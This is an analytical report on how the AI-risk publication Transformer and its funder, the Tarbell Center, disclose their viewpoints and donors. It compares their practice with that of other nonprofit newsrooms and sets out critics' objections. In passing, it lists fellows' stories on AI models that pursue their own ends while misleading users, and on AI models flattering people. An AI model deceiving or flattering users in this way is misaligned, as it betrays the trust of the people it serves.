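# Journalism and advocacy in AI risk reporting: disclosing viewpoints and funders

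## What do Transformer and the Tarbell Center disclose about their views and their money?

Since 2022, philanthropists who think advanced artificial intelligence could be very dangerous have funded journalism about it. Their money keeps Transformer, a specialist publication, free to read and pays the salaries of reporters who work in newsrooms such as Time and Bloomberg. A story about AI risk may therefore have been funded by people who worry about AI risk. The story may still be right, but readers deciding how far to trust it have good reason to want to know who paid for it and what the writer already believed.

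Journalism here means reporting and analysis whose conclusions depend on what the reporter finds. Advocacy is communication meant to win support for a conclusion or policy already chosen. Both can use the same facts and quote the same experts, so readers often can't tell them apart from the text alone. Mission-driven journalism is even harder to distinguish from advocacy, because the outlet declares a public purpose or a subject it thinks matters and often depends on donations from people who agree.

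Disclosure is one way to deal with this. Viewpoint disclosure means telling readers what an outlet or reporter believes about the subject, and funder disclosure means telling them who funds the work. An outlet can put either on a permanent page on its site (general disclosure) or in the specific articles it is relevant to (story-level disclosure).

### From a private digest to a newsroom

Transformer began as a private weekly digest that its editor, Shakeel Hashim, sent for about a year to several hundred people who worked on AI, including powerful figures in government and academia. He opened it to everyone in 2024. Hashim had been a news editor at The Economist. He had also done something close to advocacy as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement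 give priority to risks from AI.

Hashim disclosed the job himself in the post that launched the public version of Transformer, and added that he used to advise many AI safety organisations on communications. He said the digest was openly opinionated, like The Economist. He wrote of his opinions, "I don't believe in hiding them in pursuit of 'objectivity'". The opinions he listed were that AI is a very big deal, that it needs regulation, and that the powerful players in it need more scrutiny.

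A year later Hashim announced Transformer 2.0, which turned a mostly one-person newsletter into a newsroom. Jasper Jackson came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, Celia Ford joined as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Hashim also explained that the coverage rests on the premise that society might be close to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society radically. He did not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, but he said the chance is large enough to take seriously. He treats transformative AI as a hypothesis that deserves reporters' attention, which is a weaker commitment than forecasting it.

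Transformer's parent, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, shares this wish. It is a nonprofit that funds fellowships, grants and residencies for reporting on AI, and Hashim sits on its leadership team. In a fundraising appeal from September 2025, the Tarbell Center named journalists' scepticism about transformative AI as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency. It attributed this scepticism to how few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence. It wanted AI to be covered with at least as much urgency as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that understands the large-scale risks. The Tarbell Center is open about this view of what the news should contain, though it states it on a page for donors.

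### From donors to reporters

Most of the money originates with Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that it began as a vehicle for the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its communications director told Tani that AI has enormous potential for science and growth but could also pose unprecedented risks.

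The fullest public tally of the Tarbell Center's funding is a page in Trace, a database of AI safety grants that the funding platform Manifund runs. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 17 grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026, worth a total of $25,993,457.

| Donor | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
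| EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective-altruist grantmaker | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk | $150,000 | under 1% |
| Smaller individual donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Trace draws on public sources, and a funder's own record confirms only part of its figures. *Training for Good*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records a grant of $999,000 in September 2023 to the organisation that then ran the Tarbell Fellowship, equal to about 4% of what Trace attributes to Coefficient Giving. Trace's total is also incomplete, since Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names donors who are not among Trace's 11, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants, though it gives no amounts. Coefficient Giving's true share could therefore be somewhat below 89%, unless Trace has missed some of its grants too.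 Coefficient Giving would still be the dominant donor unless others had given several million dollars that Trace did not record.

According to the Good Ventures record, Open Philanthropy filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. By that classification, journalism was a means to that end. This explains why the funder cared about the programme, but it does not show that any fellow wrote to please the funder.

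The Tarbell Center funds Transformer, residencies and reporting grants. Transformer's standards page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder but doesn't give a sum. The residencies give senior writers time to report on AI; Hashim held one in 2024, and it became his present job. The grants go to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, put them at $1,000 to $20,000 each.

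Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a program that trains reporters for three months and then places them in outside newsrooms for nine. Salaries are $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time. The Tarbell Center screens applicants with a work test and an interview before they meet the host newsrooms.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center began funding institutions on a much larger scale. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that it aims to give newsrooms, new media ventures and series at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned a $500,000 pilot. The first two grants were $250,000 to the Power and Influence team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton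 and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR. Together they make up about 7% of the $10 million.

The Tarbell Center's stated priorities start with accountability reporting on the companies building the most advanced AI and investigations of lobbying and campaign finance. They also include AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, reporting on incidents, explainers, AI's transformative potential, China and the labour market. Most editors would recognise these as good subjects, and several have little to do with catastrophe. Still, by setting priorities the Center gains selection influence, which a funder has when it chooses which people, outlets and topics to pay for, even without interfering in any article.

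### Transformer's standards, rule by rule

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* opens with the publication's belief that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, and a chance that such technology would pose risks to society as a whole. The editors say they cover AI "through that lens". Beyond those core views, they express deep uncertainty, invite disagreement and encourage staff to share their own opinions.

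This is unusually direct disclosure of viewpoint, but it covers less than Hashim's 2024 launch post, in which he told readers that AI needs regulation. The core views include only claims about what might happen and no position on regulation. The narrower statement may accurately reflect a larger staff whose members differ. But for readers trying to separate journalism from advocacy, a writer's policy views matter at least as much as the writer's beliefs about probabilities, and the current rules let writers choose whether to disclose their policy views.

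Transformer names Coefficient Giving as a funder and links to the Tarbell Center's list of other donors. Funders take no part in choosing stories, and they do not review or influence the content, conclusions or framing. This separation is often called a firewall. Transformer will disclose the relationship in the article when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It takes no advertising or sponsorship, and companies cannot pay for coverage or for an opinion piece.

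Transformer also claims editorial independence from its publisher, the Tarbell Center. This claim is harder to assess because Transformer's editor, Hashim, is also on the Tarbell Center's leadership team, which Transformer discloses on its About page. Any separation between the two organisations therefore depends partly on Hashim's own judgement.

The rules for individual reporters are stricter. A reporter with a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, may not directly cover that company. The reporter may still write about its competitors or the wider industry if the article discloses the conflict. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover, bet on the price of those shares, or hold AI-related funds, although broad index funds are allowed. They refuse gifts worth more than about $50, and Transformer pays their travel costs for corporate events.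 The rules are looser for freelancers, who must report possible conflicts to their editor, and the editor decides whether to tell readers.

Before publishing criticism of a person or company, Transformer promises to put the claims to them and to reflect their reply fairly. This right of reply may do more for accuracy than a funding statement, even though it isn't a form of disclosure, because those criticized can correct errors before publication, whatever the reporter believes.

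The standards are marked as last updated on 8 September 2025, but they use the name Coefficient Giving, which the funder adopted later that year. Someone has evidently edited the page since then without changing the date. The edit was harmless, but readers cannot use the date to tell which rules applied to an older article.

### The Tarbell Center's rules

Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's executive director, describes two firewalls. According to The Media Copilot's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026), a summary of Semafor's reporting drafted with AI, one separates donors from the center's work and the other separates the center from the news organisations it funds. Crosson had similarly told Tani a year earlier that fellows and their hosts have total autonomy and that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles.

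The second firewall has some outside support. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to editors at the host publication, but would not discuss it on the record. Roose said that Newton had worked with the Tarbell Center before, through the newsletter Platformer, and that the center had not interfered. All of these people come from organisations or projects that have benefited from the money, so their testimony is limited evidence. The evidence for the first firewall comes from statements by the Tarbell Center and Coefficient Giving themselves.

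Neither firewall covers the Tarbell Center's choice of whom to fund. Its published criterion, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, is "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Its recruiting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, had a different emphasis. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described ideal applicants as people thinking deeply about transformative AI, and told them that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That statement comes closer to describing advocacy than any other in the Tarbell Center's public material, although a reporter can drive such engagement simply by explaining a bill well.

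The Tarbell Center names every donor who gives more than $10,000, and its donation page on Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, rules out anonymous gifts above that amount. The Media Copilot reports that the center asks partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive, which leaves the decision to each editor. NBC News added a disclosure to a fellow's story only after OpenAI complained.

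On 24 September 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it had returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund and would accept no more money by that route. It did so because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The six Manifund donations in Trace add up to the same $28,650, so Trace's total still includes money that the Tarbell Center no longer has. The episode is modest evidence of independence, much weaker than refusing a grant from Coefficient Giving would be. The sum was about 0.1% of recorded income, and the center objected to the intermediary's reputation, not to a donor's interest in coverage.

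### The rules applied to a story

Hashim's launch post for Transformer shows how the current standards would apply, because it discusses effective altruism's money and his own part in it. The passage on Open Philanthropy would call for a disclosure, since Open Philanthropy was a funder. Hashim disclosed that he held a residency at the Tarbell Fellowship, that Open Philanthropy paid for part of it, and that neither had editorial control, and he conceded that "the potential for bias is there". The residency was a financial tie, so the rule on reporters' conflicts plausibly covers it as well. It is less clear whether the standards cover his former job at the Centre for Effective Altruism and his past advisory work, because they do not mention former employers. He disclosed those too, along with his views on regulation, which no rule would have required him to include in the article.

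The 2025 announcement of Transformer 2.0 named no funder and referred readers to the About page for details. Both posts comply with the standards, but only the first disclosed funding to readers who weren't looking for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not among the donors in Trace. If a reporter writing about Anthropic interviewed someone at Coefficient Giving, the article would have to disclose the funding. It would not have to if it had no such interview and no other mention of a funder, even though Tani describes Open Philanthropy as a foundation with ties to Anthropic. A reporter married to an Anthropic employee could not write the story. A reporter whose close friend worked there could write it without disclosing the friendship, since the standards limit these disclosures to romantic and financial relationships and give friendship as an example of what Transformer will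 not disclose.

The rules do not cover other grantees either. If the same story quotes a researcher at a nonprofit that also depends on Coefficient Giving, the article need not mention that the publication and its expert share a backer, because the nonprofit does not fund Transformer. This could come up often. Hashim told readers in 2024 that Open Philanthropy pays for a great deal of work on AI safety, and the people who do that work are natural sources for a reporter on this beat.

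## What do critics say disclosure leaves out, and what is the reply?

A funding tie caused trouble at NBC News in October 2025. The network published a story about OpenAI using legal tactics against nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a fellow whose salary was paid by the Tarbell Center, which counted the institute among its donors.

OpenAI complained to NBC in private. According to Tani's account that December, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection. The tie predated the fellow's arrival at NBC around September 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide lists the Future of Life Institute as a donor in 2024.

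It is easy to run together two questions here, whether the story was accurate and whether NBC told readers about the tie in time.

Other outlets reported conduct similar to what NBC described, which bears on the accuracy of its story. Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, accused OpenAI of using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Calvin said this happened while California was still debating SB 53, a law on transparency at the companies building the most advanced AI. According to The Decoder, Calvin said a sheriff came to his home with a subpoena for messages exchanged with state lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. He also reported that Jason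 Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented them as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had sent the subpoenas but disagreed about why. All three reports rely heavily on Calvin and concern Encode, so they support NBC's story less than three separate investigations would. But nothing in them suggests that the funding introduced an error.

NBC handled the timing badly, because people who read the story before the complaint could not learn of the tie from the article. The center named the Future of Life Institute among its donors, but to use that list a reader would have had to know that the author was a fellow, find the center's site and recognise a name from the story. The gift was under 1% of the income that Manifund records, and it is very unlikely to have changed anything in the article. NBC should have disclosed it anyway, because readers can only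 dismiss a tie as trivial if they know about it.

Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. A media executive whose outlet had worked with the center said that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have looked inward. Both remarks are fair about the reporting's accuracy, but neither addresses the timing of the note. Its lateness also gave OpenAI something to complain about without disputing any facts.

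It is harder to settle how long a tie stays relevant. In November 2026 the American site ZeroHedge raised the question about Jasmine Sun, whom The New York Times had just hired to write about AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, Sun had received $50,000 through a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owns shares in Anthropic. The Times did not mention this when it ran Sun's essay about Anthropic's employees, on the day the company priced its initial public offering. Sun had also received money from the Tarbell Center. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for an August story on data centres, which disclosed the grant, and not for the Times essay.

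By Crosson's account, the disclosure worked as intended. But it appeared only on the article the grant funded, and a critic who worries that the writer might feel grateful or hope for another grant would want the writer's later articles to carry it too, at least for a while. The report offered no direct evidence that any funder had interfered with Sun's work.

### Choosing the reporters

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, argued in a short comment on the NBC affair that the center had already exercised its influence by deciding who won the fellowships. The center chooses its fellows before there are any articles for a firewall to protect from donors. His argument doesn't depend on evidence of meddling, and Crosson's assurances about autonomy don't answer it.

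Two partisan American newsletters took this criticism further in June 2026. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* applied it to the reporting grants. A panel of judges scores the applications, but the center's staff decide when the judges disagree, so they have the final say on the most debatable applications. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* compared the center to a patron who never tells painters what to paint but commissions only those who already paint what the patron loves, so that the galleries gradually fill with one sensibility.

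The comparison assumes that the center chooses by taste rather than skill, which is the point it needs to prove. Alexander Muse, who wrote the essay, tried to supply the evidence by applying for a grant. The form had questions about what Muse had already published on the subject and planned to write next. Muse took these as a way of learning an applicant's disposition, but most editors would ask a freelancer the same two things. Muse also announced in advance that a refusal would show the center was buying a viewpoint, but a single refusal is weak evidence in a competitive scheme. For the fellowship, the center expected to vet more than 2,000 applications for about 20 places.

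The competition for places also supports the critics' argument. With about a hundred applicants for each place, the center could fill a class with good reporters of almost any outlook, so its choices would matter a great deal even if every fellow were excellent.

Crosson told the Washington Examiner in reply that the center supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives". Host newsrooms also have a say, since they interview the applicants the center puts forward and can back out, but they can choose only from people the center has screened. Semafor, where Tani is media editor, took a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but did not explain why the agreement ended. Settling the matter would require knowing what the rejected applicants thought about AI, and neither Crosson nor the critics give figures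 on that.

Muse more convincingly points out that the same few funders pay for journalists, for fellows in government offices and for think tanks that both groups consult. A reader may take agreement among the three for independent confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than that. This does not mean that anyone is repeating what they were paid to say, because a funder who worries about AI will naturally look for people who already share the worry. Muse also alleges foreign influence on campaigns against data centres, but admits that this part of the case relies more on motive than on confession.

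### Whether fellows' stories lean towards risk

If the center's choices shape coverage, the effect should show in what fellows publish. The Washington Examiner looked for it in November 2025 by reviewing articles by that year's 16 fellows, and reported that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not say how many articles it had read or how many covered each topic, and it did not compare the fellows with other reporters. Reporters on this beat often write about safety and regulation whoever pays them, so the same could be true of almost any technology desk.

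The list of topics is more useful than the conclusion the Examiner drew from it. Fellows wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, damage to the historical record and the energy that data centres use. Some of these topics, such as cheating and energy use, also concern people who think talk of extinction is hype. Only one, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the catastrophe that most worries the center's main donors, so if the donors were paying for coverage of that risk, they got little of it.

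The Examiner could answer that any bad news about AI helps people who want it regulated, and it did argue that negative headlines suit effective altruists better than positive ones. But by that reasoning, nearly all critical reporting would count as a success for the donors. The Examiner treated good news similarly, conceding that a handful of stories described useful applications but adding that the same reporters often wrote negative pieces as well. A reporter with no slant might well have written the two stories it gave as an example, both by a fellow at the South China Morning Post. The first reported that a Chinese technology firm had made its research more efficient with AI, and the second, a few days later, covered a study on flattery by AI models and mental health.

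A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those by colleagues on the same desks in the same months, and hide the bylines from whoever classified them. Without such a test, both sides rely on impressions. Tani's impression was that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani gave no counts either, but was criticising the arrangement and had no obvious reason to flatter it. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, later portrayed organisations that warn about AI as beneficiaries of Anthropic's allies, and scoops critical of Anthropic fit poorly with that portrayal.

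Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave a more specific account of the fellows in a comment on a Tarbell Center fundraising appeal (2025). Several had contacted Hobbhahn for articles. They were often less experienced than their senior colleagues, but they had read the paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than Hobbhahn was used to. Hobbhahn stressed that "better" did not mean they agreed with the person they were interviewing.

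Researchers are well placed to catch mistakes about their own work, so the comment is some evidence. But Hobbhahn works in the field the fellows cover and was explaining a $10,000 donation to the center, which has since returned it with the rest of its Manifund money. The comment is also mainly about accuracy, and a reporter can describe every paper correctly while still picking only the alarming ones.

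### Reporters whom the newsroom does not pay

Tani's own objection was to the newsrooms that host fellows. They are short of money and find it hard to refuse an eager young reporter on the biggest story of the decade when someone else pays the salary. With trust in the media at a record low, Tani argued, editors should think twice before taking journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological view of the subject. The Examiner pointed to NBC, which announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived.

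The hosts and the funder reply that editors stay in control. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, told Tani that the funder is not involved in coverage decisions. Bajekal also said the funder has "every reason to believe" that the center and its partner newsrooms keep to standards that produce fair journalism.

Even if that is entirely true, the subsidy still affects what gets reported, because it makes an AI reporter nearly free while a courts reporter costs a full salary. An editor can control every word and still have added a beat that a donor wanted. The center would hardly deny this, since its purpose is to increase reporting on AI. In its appeal, it set a target of 10,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2030.

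The dependence can also continue after the fellowship ends. In the same appeal, the center said that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, and that it had paid for some others to stay with their hosts for another 12 months. Hoping for an extension gives a fellow an incentive to keep the center happy, and a firewall doesn't remove that incentive. None of the critics has shown that a fellow acted on it.

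Tani acknowledged that newsrooms have other such ties. Many media companies earn a commission when readers buy products they recommend, and podcast hosts read out advertisements because listeners trust them. An editor who refused money from every party with a stake in AI would also have to refuse it from OpenAI, which Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, describes as the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tani sought an outside opinion from a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media, who declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

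### What the center tells different audiences

Applicants, donors and effective altruists get somewhat different accounts of the Tarbell Center. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, called it "close to the AI safety movement". The center invites journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering AI on its fellowship page. It talks about demystifying complex technologies and holding powerful entities accountable on the job site Idealist, in words almost any journalism charity could use.

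The 2025 appeal to donors was more pointed. It warned that without strong AI journalism the world would miss "warning shots for AI risk", and promised that expert reporters could identify such incidents and convey them to decision-makers with appropriate urgency. The appeal also asked for a specialist team in every major newsroom.

Sawyer Bernath, the center's operations director, wrote a personal post in 2025 for effective altruists who might want to work there. Bernath wrote that the center is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting its staff disagree with, and gave three reasons. First, the staff are probably wrong about some things and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Second, if the center placed only reporters worried about extinction and had them all write about superintelligence, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism,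 and Bernath thought they would be right. Third, editors want stories on ordinary AI topics much more than stories about extinction, and it is hard to say which stories bear on extinction anyway, so the center has to fund a lot of work on neighbouring subjects.

That practical reason partly supports the Examiner's criticism, because it suggests that some of the variety in fellows' output reflects what editors will publish, and that some people at the center might prefer a narrower mix if they could get it. The admission about manipulation counts against the criticism, because Bernath made it to readers who would mostly have welcomed more coverage of extinction.

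The post and the appeal are largely consistent. An organisation can want more attention and expertise for a subject without deciding what reporters should conclude, just as a health charity can pay for coverage of malaria without dictating the findings. Bernath's post rules out hiring people based on their beliefs, and the appeal doesn't call for it.

The difficulty is that the appeal attributes journalists' scepticism mainly to a failure to engage with the evidence, which implies that reporters who did engage would become less sceptical. A center committed only to better reporting would count it as a success if a fellow spent a year on the evidence and concluded that the risks were overblown. The appeal hardly allows for that outcome, though Bernath's reasoning does.

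An exchange from early 2025 suggests that staff had noticed the problem. In a post distinguishing journalism from advocacy, a recent recruit to the center wrote that good journalism starts from questions and that people who only want to broadcast conclusions should do something else. The recruit also criticized AI journalism for outlets that treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A reader objected that scepticism about rapid progress is a legitimate view and that support for journalists should not depend on whether they hold it. The recruit conceded that the post had gone too far by treating sceptical articles as a failure, but still thought that too few articles presented the best arguments on both sides.

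Bernath acknowledged why the accounts might differ. Effective altruists admire people who say openly that they chose their careers because AI might cause human extinction. In a newsroom, Bernath wrote, the same statement marks the speaker as biased. Disclosing a viewpoint can therefore hurt a reporter or funder professionally, which gives an organisation working in both effective altruism and journalism a reason to be more open with one audience than the other.

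Manifund, like Good Ventures, groups the center with efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. In Trace, it lists the center under "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and under building up the field of AI safety. It tags the small gifts made through its own platform as "Advocacy", but tags an $807,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn in September 2026 as "Training pipelines".

Those tags describe one organisation doing one kind of work, so they are weak evidence of what any reporter wrote and better evidence of what donors hope for. Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000, called public understanding of AI safety a crucial lever and spoke of developing people's concern about risks that most still regard as science fiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who publishes advice for donors, described the center as sponsoring "article placement" at a reasonable price. The center did not choose that phrase, and its editors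 and fellows might well dislike it, but some prospective donors saw the grants that way.

### Criticism of Transformer itself

Nearly all of these critics write about fellowships and grants. Criticism of Transformer's own reporting is scarce, and the best-known complaint concerns an opinion piece. In *Jensen Huang should resign*, published on 9 November 2026, Hashim (2026) argued that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, should step down because he appeared to have misled staff, investors and the public about a personal relationship. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. In its summary of the ZeroHedge report, 凤凰网 mentioned the editorial alongside the fact that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. It did not explain what the funder stood to gain or dispute anything Hashim had written.

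Calling for a resignation is advocacy, and newspapers often do it in editorials. Hashim's case rested mostly on Nvidia's public statements and code of conduct, which readers could check. The article carried no note about funders, and Transformer's rules did not require one because no funder appeared in it.

Hashim cited Nvidia's repeated opposition to export controls on advanced chips as a further reason for concern, but the piece left out whether Transformer favours those controls. Readers might have wanted to know, since it would help them judge that part of the argument. The answer is not on Transformer's standards page either.

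## How do other mission-driven newsrooms handle views and funders?

The Institute for Nonprofit News, a network of 500 newsrooms, allows members to have a point of view on an issue if they are open about it. But its *Membership Standards* require them to "refrain from advocating or lobbying for action on specific policies", so they may not campaign for export controls, for example. The main exception is press freedom.

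The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* has a shorter rule: "Avoid conflicts of interest, real or perceived. Disclose unavoidable conflicts." Under this rule, reporters should first try to avoid a conflict and then disclose it if they can't, so a newsroom that takes money from an interested party and then names the funder has followed only the second half.

The institute relies more on disclosure. Many outlets used to protect their independence by not telling reporters who the funders were. The institute points out that outsiders cannot tell whether such a firewall works, so it prefers to name funders and let readers judge. Members name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, and anonymous gifts should generally make up no more than 15% of revenue.

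Donors may still pay for coverage of a subject they choose. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, which follows the institute's model text, allows "donations to support the coverage of particular topics" as long as the newsroom keeps control of the coverage. Some newsrooms are more cautious. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses nearly the same text without that clause. Under its *Guiding principles for our nonprofit newsroom*, The Badger Project reviews gifts for a beat, "especially if funders have an interest in related policy outcomes". A gift from Coefficient Giving for AI coverage would call for such a review, since the funder also pays for work on AI safety.

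Transformer discloses more about its viewpoint than the institute requires, stating both what it believes and what it does not claim to know. It is looser than the institute on policy. It encourages staff and contributors to share their opinions, and its rules do not ban campaigning for a law. Hashim's call for Jensen Huang to resign would probably have been acceptable under either set of rules if labelled as opinion, but an editorial demanding tighter export controls would be acceptable only under Transformer's.

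The institute also looks for a disclaimer on stories about any company, organisation or public issue in which a director, executive or editorial employee has a business or personal interest. This is broader than Transformer's disclosure rule, which covers only romantic and financial ties. But Transformer also takes a reporter with a serious conflict off the story, which protects readers better than a disclaimer does.

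Under an additional rule for newsrooms inside larger nonprofits with non-news missions, editorial staff should be employed independently and should not answer to the parent's board, and donors should be able to choose whether to support the newsroom or the parent. The rule exists to stop a parent's goals from steering the newsroom. Although the Tarbell Center can fairly say that its mission is journalism, the same concern applies because it wants more coverage of one subject and Hashim helps lead both the center and its newsroom.

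Applying these standards takes judgement. Devon Dunkle, membership manager at the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), said in *What it means to be an INN member* that INN had declined some applicants because they asked readers to take action on behalf of a movement. Religious publications that follow the doctrine they cover may also fail to meet the standards. But outlets that focus on one subject can still join. Sentient, which reports on factory farming, is a member even though its donors include animal-welfare funders such as the Stray Dog Institute.

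### The Texas Tribune's blanket paragraph

The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit founded in 2009 to cover the state's politics, at first added a disclosure note to any story that mentioned one of its donors or corporate sponsors. In May 2012 it replaced these notes with a general paragraph at the bottom of stories, which referred readers to the disclosure pages on its site.

The Texas Tribune said the paragraph was meant to keep the details of its business out of the newsroom while still letting readers check for conflicts. That was a respectable reason, because an editor who has to look up whether a source is a donor soon learns who the donors are, which weakens a firewall that depends on editors not knowing.

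The paragraph failed for two reasons. Other news organisations republished the Tribune's stories without it. Readers on the Tribune's own site saw it but had to search through lists to find out whether anyone in the story had given money. After months of criticism, the Tribune went back to naming donors and sponsors in each story where they appeared, with a threshold of $1,000.

At the same time, it published the exact amount each corporate sponsor had given, however small, and whether it was in cash or in kind. It also listed which foundations had supported particular areas of coverage, and promised to disclose its financial ties to panellists at its events.

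The Tarbell Center has had the Tribune's problem from the start, because its fellows' stories always appear on other organisations' sites, while its donor list is on its own. If NBC had applied the Tribune's rule to the Tarbell Center's donors, it would have had to name the Future of Life Institute in its OpenAI story from the beginning. The rule is easy to follow, since an editor only has to compare the names in a story with the donor list. However, it misses donors who have a stake in a story but are not named in it.

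### Screening and refusing money

Before it has any funding to disclose, the Associated Press says, it starts with its own priorities, looks for foundations that fund those areas, and reviews each one's commitment to editorial independence. Before 2017 it had taken grants only from the Knight Foundation, but it later had 16 funders. The review as described is about whether a foundation will interfere, so a foundation that cares strongly about the subject can still pass. For example, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical research, pays for the AP's health and science coverage.

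The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, kept funders further away. Under its *Gift Acceptance Policy*, it took no assignments or commissions from them, and they were not supposed to contact reporters or editors directly. It listed donors of $250 or more and identified funders as such whenever a story mentioned them. Executives could refer unusual gifts to a board committee, and the organisation promised to report each year how many gifts it had accepted that way. Publishing that number is a good idea that other newsrooms could easily copy.

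In *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism*, Cattel (2026) reports that Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks that donors pose no greater risk of bias than advertisers and that newsrooms can easily adapt the rules they developed for advertisers. This is persuasive about interference, since an editor can refuse a donor's request as easily as an advertiser's. It is less persuasive about selection influence, because a foundation that pays for an AI reporter wants more reporting on AI, whereas a car maker mostly wants readers to see its advertisement.

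ProPublica's finances may have protected it more than any such rule, because a newsroom with many backers can risk upsetting one of them. While Tofel worked there, ProPublica raised more than $225 million from sources other than its founding funders, and its staff grew from just over 20 to more than 160.

In 2013 PBS, the American public television network, announced *Pension Peril*, a series on the retirement benefits of public employees. It did not disclose that a $3.5 million grant from the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire with a history of involvement in pension reform, had paid for the series. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, the producing station, WNET, said that the foundation had never tried to direct the reporting. WNET still returned the grant less than three months after the series began.

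PBS asks whether reasonable viewers would conclude that a funder had bought influence, "whether or not their conclusions are justified". This test is demanding and in some ways unfair, because a company that dislikes a story can create the suspicion itself by publicising who paid for it. But PBS could have resisted such suspicion much more easily if it had named Arnold's foundation at the start.

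Many newsrooms have no written policy on disclosing funders. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, 68% of 293 nonprofit news organisations had one, but 72% of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had taken grants did not. This matters for the Tarbell Center because the Center leaves disclosure to its host newsrooms, and the commercial ones are less likely to have a policy.

In the same survey, six of 138 outlets reported changing content because of donors, and four of those said they "hardly ever" did so. The true number may be higher, since newsrooms have little reason to admit this, but the survey is not evidence that donors routinely rewrite stories.

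### Outlets that declare a view

Mother Jones, a left-leaning American magazine, has long done investigative reporting from a political viewpoint. The Center for Investigative Reporting's *Editorial Standards and Practices*, which covers the magazine, calls for reporting that holds power to account and inspires change. Staff should follow the facts "while acknowledging where we're coming from" and disclose in the story any conflict of interest that could reasonably be perceived. The standards do not set out the magazine's beliefs. Regular readers hardly need to be told them, but a new reader of Transformer could not guess its view of transformative AI as easily, so Transformer's explicit statement is more useful.

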